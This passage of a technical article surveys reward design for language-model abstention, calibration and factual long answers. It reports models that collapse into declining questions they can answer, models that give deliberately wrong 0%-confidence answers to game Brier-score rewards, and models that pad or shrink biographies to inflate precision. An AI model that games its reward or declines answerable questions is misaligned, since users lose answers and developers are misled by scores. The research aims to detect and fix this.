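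*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, run in January on two smaller models with multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Without an "I don't know" option, Granite (2 billion parameters) got 46.8% right and Qwen (4 billion) got 67.5%.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined |
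|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Qwen's behaviour changed gradually, and at the highest reward its selective accuracy was about 82%. Granite went from declining almost nothing to declining everything. With only about 100 test questions, luck could easily shift a result by five points, but it couldn't explain Granite's jump.

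The same Granite model had the opposite problem on open-ended maths questions. Before training, it said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them, so its groups almost never contained an abstention to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it abstained on none of them.

### A separate model for each penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* describes Reinforced Hesitation, a method that trains a separate model for each size of penalty for wrong answers. One series of models worked on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, about 15% of the answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, fewer than 2% were wrong, and the models declined 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

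The higher penalties were riskier. At a penalty of 10, the model was declining 97% of the easy puzzles by about step 80 of training, but 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining everything.

The method also worked on competition maths problems with a model of 4 billion parameters. The last two columns of this table apply two different penalties to each model's answers:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score at a penalty of 1 | Score at a penalty of 10 |
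|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 60 | 35 |

Each model does best at the penalty it trained on, although models trained on neighbouring penalties sometimes swapped ranks in the full comparison of five penalties. The most cautious model gives up about 26 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid fewer than nine wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if mistakes carry a heavy penalty.

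A user could also combine the models by asking the most cautious one first and moving to a less cautious one whenever it declines to answer. On the maths problems, a chain that ended with the penalty-1 model got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, using an average of 1.5 queries per problem. At a penalty of 1, the chain scores 81.7, hardly better than the penalty-1 model's 81.4 on its own. Adding the model trained without a penalty to the end of the chain raised the share of correct answers to 90% and wrong answers to 10%.

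### Learning to decline too early

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that TruthRL's rewards often make a model cautious before it has learned what it can answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions people had typed into Google. Early in training, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell. In the run that used only 64 questions per update, the abstention rate reached 100% and learning stopped.

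They trace this to the makeup of the groups. Early in training, the most common kind of group that affects abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group an abstention always has a positive advantage, so training reinforces declining far more than answering.

Under their remedy, abstaining earns a point if no reply in the group is correct and loses a point otherwise. In the first half of training, a random half of the questions instead use the ordinary reward for correct answers, which treats abstentions the same as wrong answers and so doesn't encourage abstaining. When they used the ordinary reward for all the questions in this stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never started again.

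| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama, fixed rewards | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, fixed rewards | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

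Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models, using a reliability score that gives zero to a model that declines every question. But at the penalty used in training, the very cautious version of Qwen scores higher than the KARL version. The cautious version lost many correct answers but avoided even more wrong ones.

KARL's reward also encourages answering when the chance of being correct is below the 50% threshold. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight answers has an 83% chance of containing at least one correct answer. The reward would therefore usually encourage the model to answer, even though it would be wrong 80% of the time.

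*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. It calculates advantages as usual, then adds 1 − 2p to each abstention's advantage, where p is the share of correct answers among the group's attempts. This encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. An earlier version, which lowered accuracy by 0.76 points, changed the reward itself. That also changed the group's average and so weakened the signal from rare correct answers.

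The final version abstained more appropriately than TruthRL on 17 of 31 test sets, with almost identical average accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). This is weak evidence of an improvement, because if the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable would still occur about 36% of the time, and the comparison uses only one training run per method.

### How losing questions can silence the rest

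Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can stop answering even the questions it knows. Write s for the probability that it answers a question, and v for the log-odds of answering, so that s = 1/(1 + e^−v). Training changes v. The derivation has three steps:

1. Answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average and abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is s × m. Its slope with respect to v is s(1 − s)m.
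2. The pull towards the original model has slope −β × s(1 − s)(v − v₀), where v₀ is the original log-odds and β is the strength of the pull.
3. The total push on v is therefore s(1 − s)[m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both parts. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time, and it approaches zero as the answer rate does. The pull towards the original model is therefore weakest when the model has moved furthest from it.

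If each question had its own v, questions with a positive m would still recover, and the model would end up close to the correct threshold. The problem arises when the model's willingness to answer is shared across many questions. Suppose λ is 4.5, which gives a threshold of 82%, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Answering gains an average of 0.45 points on the first half and loses an average of 3.4 on the second. The losses outweigh the gains, so training lowers the shared willingness, and the model starts declining both kinds of question.

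It could raise its reward to 0.225 points per question by learning to distinguish them, but a model that rarely answers gets few graded answers to learn from. Its average reward has still risen from about −1.5 to nearly 0, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

The collapse requires three conditions: answering every question must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited signal that controls whether the model answers, and the model must sometimes abstain during training. The second condition is plausible for real models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced the decision to answer or abstain in each of ten models to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total.

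Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, using trivia questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. The model had to start each response with one of two words, one leading to an answer and the other to a refusal, so they could directly read the probability that it would answer. They then tracked 500 separate questions that the model was good at.

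Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control run removed the reward signal from the questions the model was bad at and kept everything else the same, including the pull towards the original model. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. In the collapsed model, the push from the reward had fallen to zero and the pull towards the original model to almost zero, as the theory predicts.

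A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. Its median probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The average over the 500 questions recovered only to 0.65, so the model still declined many questions it could answer. A developer who stopped training after 5,000 steps would have seen no sign of recovery.

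### Why the size of the penalty can disappear

The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter runs did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the division can't have caused their collapse. Dividing causes a different problem, which the algebra shows for a group with only two reward values.

Let the higher reward be a and the lower one b, and let k be the share of replies that earn a.

1. The average reward is b + k(a − b).
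2. A reply that earns a is above the average by (1 − k)(a − b), and one that earns b is below it by k(a − b).
3. The standard deviation is (a − b)√(k(1 − k)).
4. Dividing gives advantages of √((1 − k)/k) for the better replies and −√(k/(1 − k)) for the worse ones.

The gap a − b has cancelled out. Here is a group of eight with six abstentions and two wrong answers:

| Penalty | Advantage without dividing: abstain / wrong | Advantage after dividing: abstain / wrong |
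|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 / −0.75 | 0.58 / −1.73 |
| 9 | 2.25 / −6.75 | 0.58 / −1.73 |

After the division, this group gives the model the same training signal whether the penalty for a mistake is one point or nine. Only groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions still carry some information about the penalty's size. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

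Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can also change the threshold for answering. When a model has almost stopped answering, a group of G replies usually contains at most one answer. That answer gets an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. If q is the probability that the answer is right, its average advantage is (2q − 1)√(G − 1), so training encourages answering whenever q is above 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, training would encourage the model to answer a question it gets right 60% of the time, although each attempt loses 1.2 points on average.

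At a penalty of 1 the correct threshold is already 50%, so this does no harm. TruthRL and TIAR both use that penalty.

### Training one model for many targets

If a model could follow a confidence target stated in its prompt, there would be no need to train a separate model for each penalty. Wu and colleagues tried to train such a model by drawing a random target between 0% and 100% for each training question and applying the matching penalty. The model declined to answer about equally often at every target, and it declined too often even at 0%, where it should always answer. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning so many different rules at once.

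*Honesty over Accuracy* reports a similarly disappointing result. When the prompt stated the penalty, the model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between penalties of 0 and 10, while the rates of the separately trained models spanned 34 points.

In October 2026, He and colleagues showed that one model can learn to follow different targets. After reproducing the earlier failure with GRPO, they made two changes. They still subtracted the group's average reward but stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also multiplied the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b, raising b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. High targets therefore carried their full penalties early on, when the model had to learn to tell targets apart, and smaller penalties later, when large ones would have made training unstable.

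For a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over eight test sets in maths, science and factual knowledge, raising the target from 10% to 90% had these effects:

| Target | Declined | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 19% | about 68% |
| 90% | about 49% | about 81% |

Both changes mattered. The abstention rates for different targets became nearly identical again when the researchers either restored the division or kept b at 1 throughout. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. All these values of b give the same best decision at every target, so rewards that are equivalent in theory can train very different behaviour.

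The average of 81% is still below the 90% target. The shortfall was largest on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, where selective accuracy was 38 percentage points below the target on average. On harder maths problems from the AIME competition, the model generally met its targets and responded to target changes as small as one percentage point.

### Answering everything and deciding later

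The other approach removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and the user's software hides answers whose confidence is below the chosen threshold. The reward combines a score for the stated confidence with a score for correctness, to discourage deliberately wrong answers.

This keeps the push on the model's confidence from vanishing. If a model states 1% confidence in answers that are right 90% of the time, the slope of the expected Brier score is 2 × (0.90 − 0.01) = 1.78, which pushes the confidence up strongly. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way increased its coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. But they calculated the confidence from the model's internal state and did not test whether the model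 could state it in words.

Wu and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence. On 100 very hard maths problems, it got 39.5% right, slightly more than the 36.1% after ordinary training. A correct answer had a 90% chance of getting higher confidence than a wrong one, up from 79%.

The model had trained only on maths, but it also became better calibrated on SimpleQA's factual questions. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 82 percentage points to 46. That is a large improvement, but the model was still badly overconfident, as it was right only 6% of the time.

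He et al. compared their method with the confidence training of Damani et al. at two model sizes. For a target accuracy t, the score gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and it is averaged over targets from 0% to 90%. The shortfall is the average amount by which selective accuracy falls below the target.

| Size and method | Average shortfall | Average score |
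|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, target in the prompt | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 4 billion, stated confidence | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 30 billion, target in the prompt | 0.1 points | 0.261 |
| 30 billion, stated confidence | 2.5 points | 0.236 |

The 9-point shortfall is probably misleading. The smaller model fell short by exactly 9.0 points on four of the eight test sets, including one where it got 93% of the answers right. We would expect this if the model never stated a confidence of 90%, and so declined every question at that target, and the calculation treated having no answers as 0% accuracy. The scores are more informative, and they favour a different method at each model size.

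Neither method coped with SimpleQA Verified. All four scores on it were negative, so a model that declined every question would have done better.

When a model states its confidence, one answer serves every user, whatever their threshold. But this gives coarser control, because the model in this comparison only stated multiples of 10%. It also uses compute on answers that the user may never see.

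### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on whether answering everything would gain or lose points. Granite got about 47% of the medical questions right, so at thresholds of 25% and 37.5%, answering everything scored better than declining everything, and Granite declined at most 7% of questions. At the higher thresholds, declining everything scored better, and Granite declined 78% of questions at 50% and all of them at 65%. Qwen got 67.5% right, which is above all four thresholds, and never collapsed into declining nearly everything.

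The condition also fits KARL's experiments. Before training, Llama got 38.7% of the questions right and declined 6.0%, so it would have been right less than half the time even if it had answered all the declined questions correctly. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL may have avoided collapse because its questions came with helpful documents. With those documents, the version that answered nearly every question got 60% right.

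Losing points on average doesn't always lead to collapse. On the competition maths problems, a model that answered everything got 88.6% right, below the 91% needed to break even with a penalty of 10, yet the model trained with that penalty declined only about a third of the problems. On the logic puzzles, the penalty-10 model recovered from near-total abstention on easy puzzles within a few hundred steps, while the 7-billion-parameter trivia model needed thousands.

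One likely reason is the timing of the decision. The trivia models had to choose between answering and refusing with their first word. The logic-puzzle models could reason through the problem first, which may show them whether they can solve it and so give them a signal that varies from question to question. No experiment here changed only the timing, so this explanation is a guess. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in the model's own words.

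The failures with explicit targets have a clearer explanation, because restoring the division by the standard deviation was enough to bring the failure back. But the division may not explain every case. The logic-puzzle models in *Honesty over Accuracy* were trained without it, and if the maths model whose prompt stated the penalty was also trained without it, something else must have weakened its response to the penalty. He and colleagues' experiments with b suggest that the scale of the rewards is a possible cause.

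Developers can check for collapse by regularly forcing the model to answer a fixed set of questions and comparing the results with how often it chooses to answer them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, this comparison would have revealed the problem within ten steps, while the average reward was still improving.

These experiments cover a narrow range of models and tasks. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. The questions, mainly trivia, maths and multiple-choice exams, had short answers that a program or another model could mark right or wrong. If a long answer contains nine true claims and one false one, a single reward for the whole answer doesn't identify which claim the model should have left out.

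The effect on other abilities is also uncertain. TruthRL raised the share of school maths problems that Llama answered correctly from 83.0% to 84.6%. But when Gao and colleagues trained Llama with the same rewards on different questions, the share of difficult reasoning tasks it answered correctly fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, while the share it declined rose from 2.1% to 28.1%.

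## What if the reporter also decides what is being asked?

Every remedy for skipped questions assumes that someone other than the reporter wrote the list of questions, but some reporters write their own. The blogger Scott Alexander has published predictions every year since 2014 and scored them at year's end. *Grading My 2021 Predictions* includes an 80% chance that Andrew Yang would be mayor of New York and a 5% chance that Californians would recall their governor, Gavin Newsom. If those probabilities were exactly right, the expected Brier scores would be 0.16 and 0.0475. Someone who only wanted a better (lower) average could leave out the New York question and add questions about ten other governors who were unlikely to lose their jobs.

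None of the usual corrections would detect selection by a reporter who chooses the questions. The reporter answers every question they ask, so coverage is always 100% and there are no missing scores to fill in with a group's score. In a two-way model with a single reporter, the question effects can fit every score exactly, so the model can't estimate the reporter's skill. If a second reporter forecasts the same list, we can compare the two, but only on questions the first one picked.

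People often judge such lists by calibration instead, since a year of predictable events shouldn't by itself improve calibration. But the choice of questions can still hide a weakness. Suppose a forecasting firm gives a 90% chance to each of ten events that its clients care about, and only six happen. The firm also publishes forecasts on 90 easier questions, also at 90%, and 81 of those events happen. Its overall record at 90% is 87 out of 100, which looks excellent, and a client reading it would not learn that the rate was only 60% on the questions clients care about.

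Alexander mentions that his readers argue every year about forecasts of 50%. Whoever writes the list can word such a prediction as "this will happen" or "this will not happen", and the forecast is 50% either way. If a coin toss decides the wording, half of the statements will come true on average, whatever the real probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about the events can therefore expect perfect calibration at 50%.

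The remedy is to have an outsider set the questions. For example, one team could turn every answerable question raised in a newspaper into a forecasting question, then give forecasters a random few each day. The forecasters would have to answer questions the public cares about, whether easy or hard. ForecastBench similarly generates questions from economic statistics and other data. A firm that answers only its clients' questions also has less room to pick easy ones, if it publishes the results for all of them.

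### A wrong answer with 0% confidence

A language model that states its confidence in its own answer also decides what is being asked, because the forecast is about whichever answer it chose. If it is asked for the capital of Australia, it could answer "Canberra" with 99% confidence or "Paris" with 0%. Both forecasts are honest, but the second gets the better Brier score.

If a model's answer has probability q of being correct and the model honestly reports q, its expected Brier score is q(1 − q). The slope of this expression is 1 − 2q, which is positive when q is below one half. In that range, making the answer less likely to be correct improves the score by lowering it.

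A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.21 points. If it answers more carelessly and has a 10% chance, its expected loss falls to 0.09, and if it deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it loses nothing. Above a 50% chance, small improvements in accuracy reduce the expected loss, but even a model that is right 90% of the time has an expected loss of 0.09 and would do better by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

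Adding a reward for correctness can remove the incentive. If a correct answer earns α points and the Brier score is then subtracted, an honest model expects

αq − q(1 − q),

whose slope is α − 1 + 2q. The table shows this expected reward for different values of α.

| Weight of correctness α | q = 0% | q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
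| 0.5 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1.71 |

When α is below 1, a serious attempt beats a deliberately wrong answer only if q is above 1 − α. Che and colleagues prove that any α above 1 makes the slope positive everywhere, so the model always gains by becoming more accurate. At α = 1 the slope is 2q, which is positive except at q = 0.

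The flat point could matter for questions that the model almost never gets right. If the model states 0% confidence and is correct, it earns 1 point for correctness and loses 1 point for the bad forecast. Its total is zero, the same as for a wrong answer at that confidence, so the reward does not reinforce the rare correct answer. With α = 2, the correct answer scores one point more than a wrong one. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a weight above 1, and they used 2 in their experiments.

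### Models that find the loophole

Training does sometimes lead models to these deliberately wrong answers. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) on two sets of maths problems and two sets of questions about supplied passages. In one of the passage sets, they had removed two passages at random, so the model sometimes lacked the fact it needed. These are the shares of that set's questions that the model answered correctly:

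| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score and correctness, α = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier score and correctness, α = 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(For the third row, they doubled the Brier penalty instead of halving the correctness reward, which creates the same incentives.)

With the Brier score alone, accuracy was at most 0.03% on each of the four sets, including easy maths problems that the model could otherwise get right 95% of the time. With α = 0.5, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if it gave up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right.

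Developers could easily miss the problem, because it doesn't always appear. With α at 0.5, accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of maths problems but hardly changed on the other. On the hard problems in that second set, the model was right about 32% of the time, so giving up would have earned a higher reward on many of them, but the model never learned to do that in training. At α = 1, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of correctness-only training on all four sets, so the flat point did little harm.

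Some of the deliberately wrong answers were "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The graders counted these as wrong, but the model was in effect abstaining below a confidence threshold of 1 − α. At α = 0.5, the incentive is the same as under a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. A user who wanted the model to abstain below 50% might not mind, but a user who wanted to see a guess labelled 40% no longer gets one.

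### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with its answer, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness minus the Brier score, which is the α = 1 version above. Averaging the abstention reward over every threshold gives the same reward.

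They prove that a model maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and honestly stating its chance of being right, as the averaging argument also implies. The proof describes the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of these questions so that the model couldn't answer many of them reliably. They tested it on similar questions (HotpotQA) and on six other datasets. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

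| Training | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: correct | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 37 points and was wrong 37% of the time, as would happen if it gave every answer 100% confidence. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, but produced about one fewer correct answer per 100. In a separate run on maths problems, it reduced the calibration error from 26 points to 10 and barely changed accuracy.

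However, a model can have a low calibration error without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Stating 62% confidence in every HotpotQA answer would have produced almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. The RLCR model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. RLCR therefore trained the model to match its confidence to its overall accuracy and, to a lesser extent, to give higher confidence to the answers that were right.

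Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error was still only 9 points, and its replies were less than half as long.

The 21-point error on the other datasets is still large. When asked the same question from those datasets several times, the model also sometimes gave different answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be correct.

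### Why the score has to be bounded

RLCR wouldn't work with every strictly proper rule. Suppose an honest model becomes slightly more accurate, so that a few answers that would have been wrong are now correct. Each of them gains α points. But the model had stated low confidence in these answers, and the scoring rule penalizes low confidence more when an answer is right than when it is wrong. The model's total reward rises only if α is larger than the increase in the penalty.

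Under the Brier score, the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong at confidence q is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q. This is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness always offsets it. Under the log score, the extra penalty is ln((1 − q)/q), which is 4.6 at a confidence of 1%. It grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed reward for correctness can offset it at every confidence level.

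With the log score and α = 1, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than any honest attempt that has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. When Tan and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell from 63% to 20% on the easy questions with missing passages, and to almost zero on one of the maths sets.

They also tried a much smaller log penalty, equivalent to α = 5.3, which leaves an incentive to get worse only when the chance of being right is below about 0.5%. Accuracy then stayed close to that of correctness-only training. A developer who prefers the log score can therefore still use it, either with a large correctness reward or by ruling out confidences very close to 0% or 100%, which limits the extra penalty.

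### Choosing what to claim in a long answer

A model asked for a footballer's biography decides which facts to include, how many, and how obvious they are. It keeps this freedom even when it has to state a confidence for each fact. Tan and colleagues describe LoVeC, a method that has the model attach a confidence to every sentence and rewards the model with a log score. A sentence such as "he is a person", stated with 100% confidence, would get a perfect score.

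Most measures of long answers don't use confidences. FActScore, a well-known example, uses a language model to split the text into short claims and check each one against Wikipedia. Its score, factual precision, is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Like a forecaster's average, precision can be expected to improve whenever a new item is likely to do better than the average of the existing ones. If 12 of 24 claims are right, adding any claim with more than a 50% chance of being right improves the expected precision. Adding 12 obvious truths raises precision to 67%, and deleting everything except one safe claim raises it to 100%.

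Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to write biographies that were nothing but padding, either stating only the obvious or repeating one safe fact in different words. They also built a filter, Core, which removes such claims before the rest are checked.

| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B, stating the obvious | 83% | 36% |
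| Mistral 7B, repeating itself | 78% | 22% |
| GPT-2, stating the obvious | 82% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, can produce few correct facts about most people, yet without the filter its empty biographies scored far above Mistral's real ones. Its attempts to repeat a fact scored only 35%, probably because it first had to produce a correct one.

Core starts with statements that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "this person breathes". It weights each claim by how unlikely the claim would be if we knew only those statements. It then selects the claims with the greatest total weight, leaving out any that another selected claim implies. In a further test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and added padding. The damaged biographies could get higher FActScores than the originals, but they never did when Core was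 used.

The filter doesn't help against omission. A biography with one informative, correct claim still has a precision of 100%.

### Answers that shrink in training

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for making models more factual, then gave every version the same tests. These are the results of three of the methods on 490 biographies, with web searches as the evidence:

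| Version | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 34% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37% |

(Precision is averaged over biographies, so it differs from the ratio of the two columns before it.)

The FAITH model had the highest precision because it wrote very little. When asked for a biography, it typically wrote one very short sentence. FAITH's developers proposed it as a general method for making models more factual, but its training suits short questions. The training examples are brief reference answers, and the reward counts a reply as correct if it appears anywhere in the reference answer, so a single word is the safest reply.

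On a second test, with general requests for information, FAITH's replies averaged only 0.1 claims. Its precision was 10% if replies without claims counted as zero and 78% if they were left out. The original model scored 62%, so FAITH ranks last or first depending on how empty replies are treated.

FLAME and FactGRPO are better evidence of what happens when developers train on precision, because both use it in their rewards. The model trained with FLAME made 15% fewer claims than the original model without becoming more precise. When Amatya and colleagues repeated FactGRPO in its original setting, precision rose by about one percentage point on biographies and three on general requests, while the number of supported claims fell by about 10% on both. FactGRPO's developers had reported gains in both precision and detail, but Amatya and colleagues used only a tenth as much training, so their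 results don't refute those gains.

Training for factuality doesn't always shorten answers. A fourth method, KnowRL, whose reward also suits short questions, made biographies longer and less precise. But Amatya and colleagues found that most of the change in length came from the example answers used in the first stage of training, before the reward had any effect. They also trained each version only once.

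### Adding a term for recall

The usual way to discourage very short answers is to reward recall as well. Nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in a biography, so evaluators choose a number K and treat K supported claims as a full answer. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, its recall is S/K, up to a maximum of 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When S is no larger than K, it simplifies to

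F1@K = 2S/(T + K).

Here are four invented answers:

| Answer | Precision | F1@20 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 100% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 90% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 12 right, 12 wrong | 50% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 12 right, 12 wrong, and 8 obvious truths | 62.5% | 0.77 | 0.56 |

With the recall term included, the one-claim answer ranks last, and so does FAITH. After a language model removed irrelevant claims, FAITH's F1@20 on biographies was 0.04, compared with 0.33 for the original model.

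But the formula has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score, so it also encourages guessing. Until the answer reaches K supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above F1/2. For the answer with 12 right and 12 wrong claims at K = 20, that threshold is 27%, so a model that follows this incentive will add claims that are probably false.

The ranking also depends on K. The short, accurate answer scores higher than the half-wrong one at K = 20 but lower at K = 40. Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims across the models they are testing, so adding a model that makes many claims can change every model's score. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. That shift is several times larger than the only significant improvement they found in any of the versions that write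 longer answers, which was 0.017 for FactGRPO on biographies.

Rewarding recall also makes padding more attractive, because adding an obvious truth now raises both parts of the score. In FactGRPO, the main part of the reward is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of correct claims and T is the total number of claims. Because of the extra 1, one correct claim out of one earns 0.50 and ten out of ten earn 0.91, which discourages very short answers without needing a K. But a true claim that doesn't address the request counts as much as one that does. The reward includes a separate score for relevance, but this had little influence, and the average reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims. Irrelevant claims appeared in about two fifths of the answers from each version that wrote at length, so the FactGRPO reward probably didn't introduce them.

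Evaluators can remove irrelevant claims before scoring, as Amatya and colleagues did. This lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests. But when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with only 55% of the removals. The filter therefore also lowers scores by removing relevant facts, so the true drops are probably smaller.

The choice of evidence matters even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web searches, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking changed. A model checked this way gets a higher score by sticking to facts that are easy to look up, because a true claim counts as false if the checker can't find support for it.

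An evaluator could instead list in advance the facts that a good answer should contain, much as an outside question-setter chooses the questions for forecasters. Padding would then add nothing to the score, and leaving out a difficult fact would lower it. But someone would have to write a list for every request, and a model would get no credit for finding an important fact that wasn't on it.
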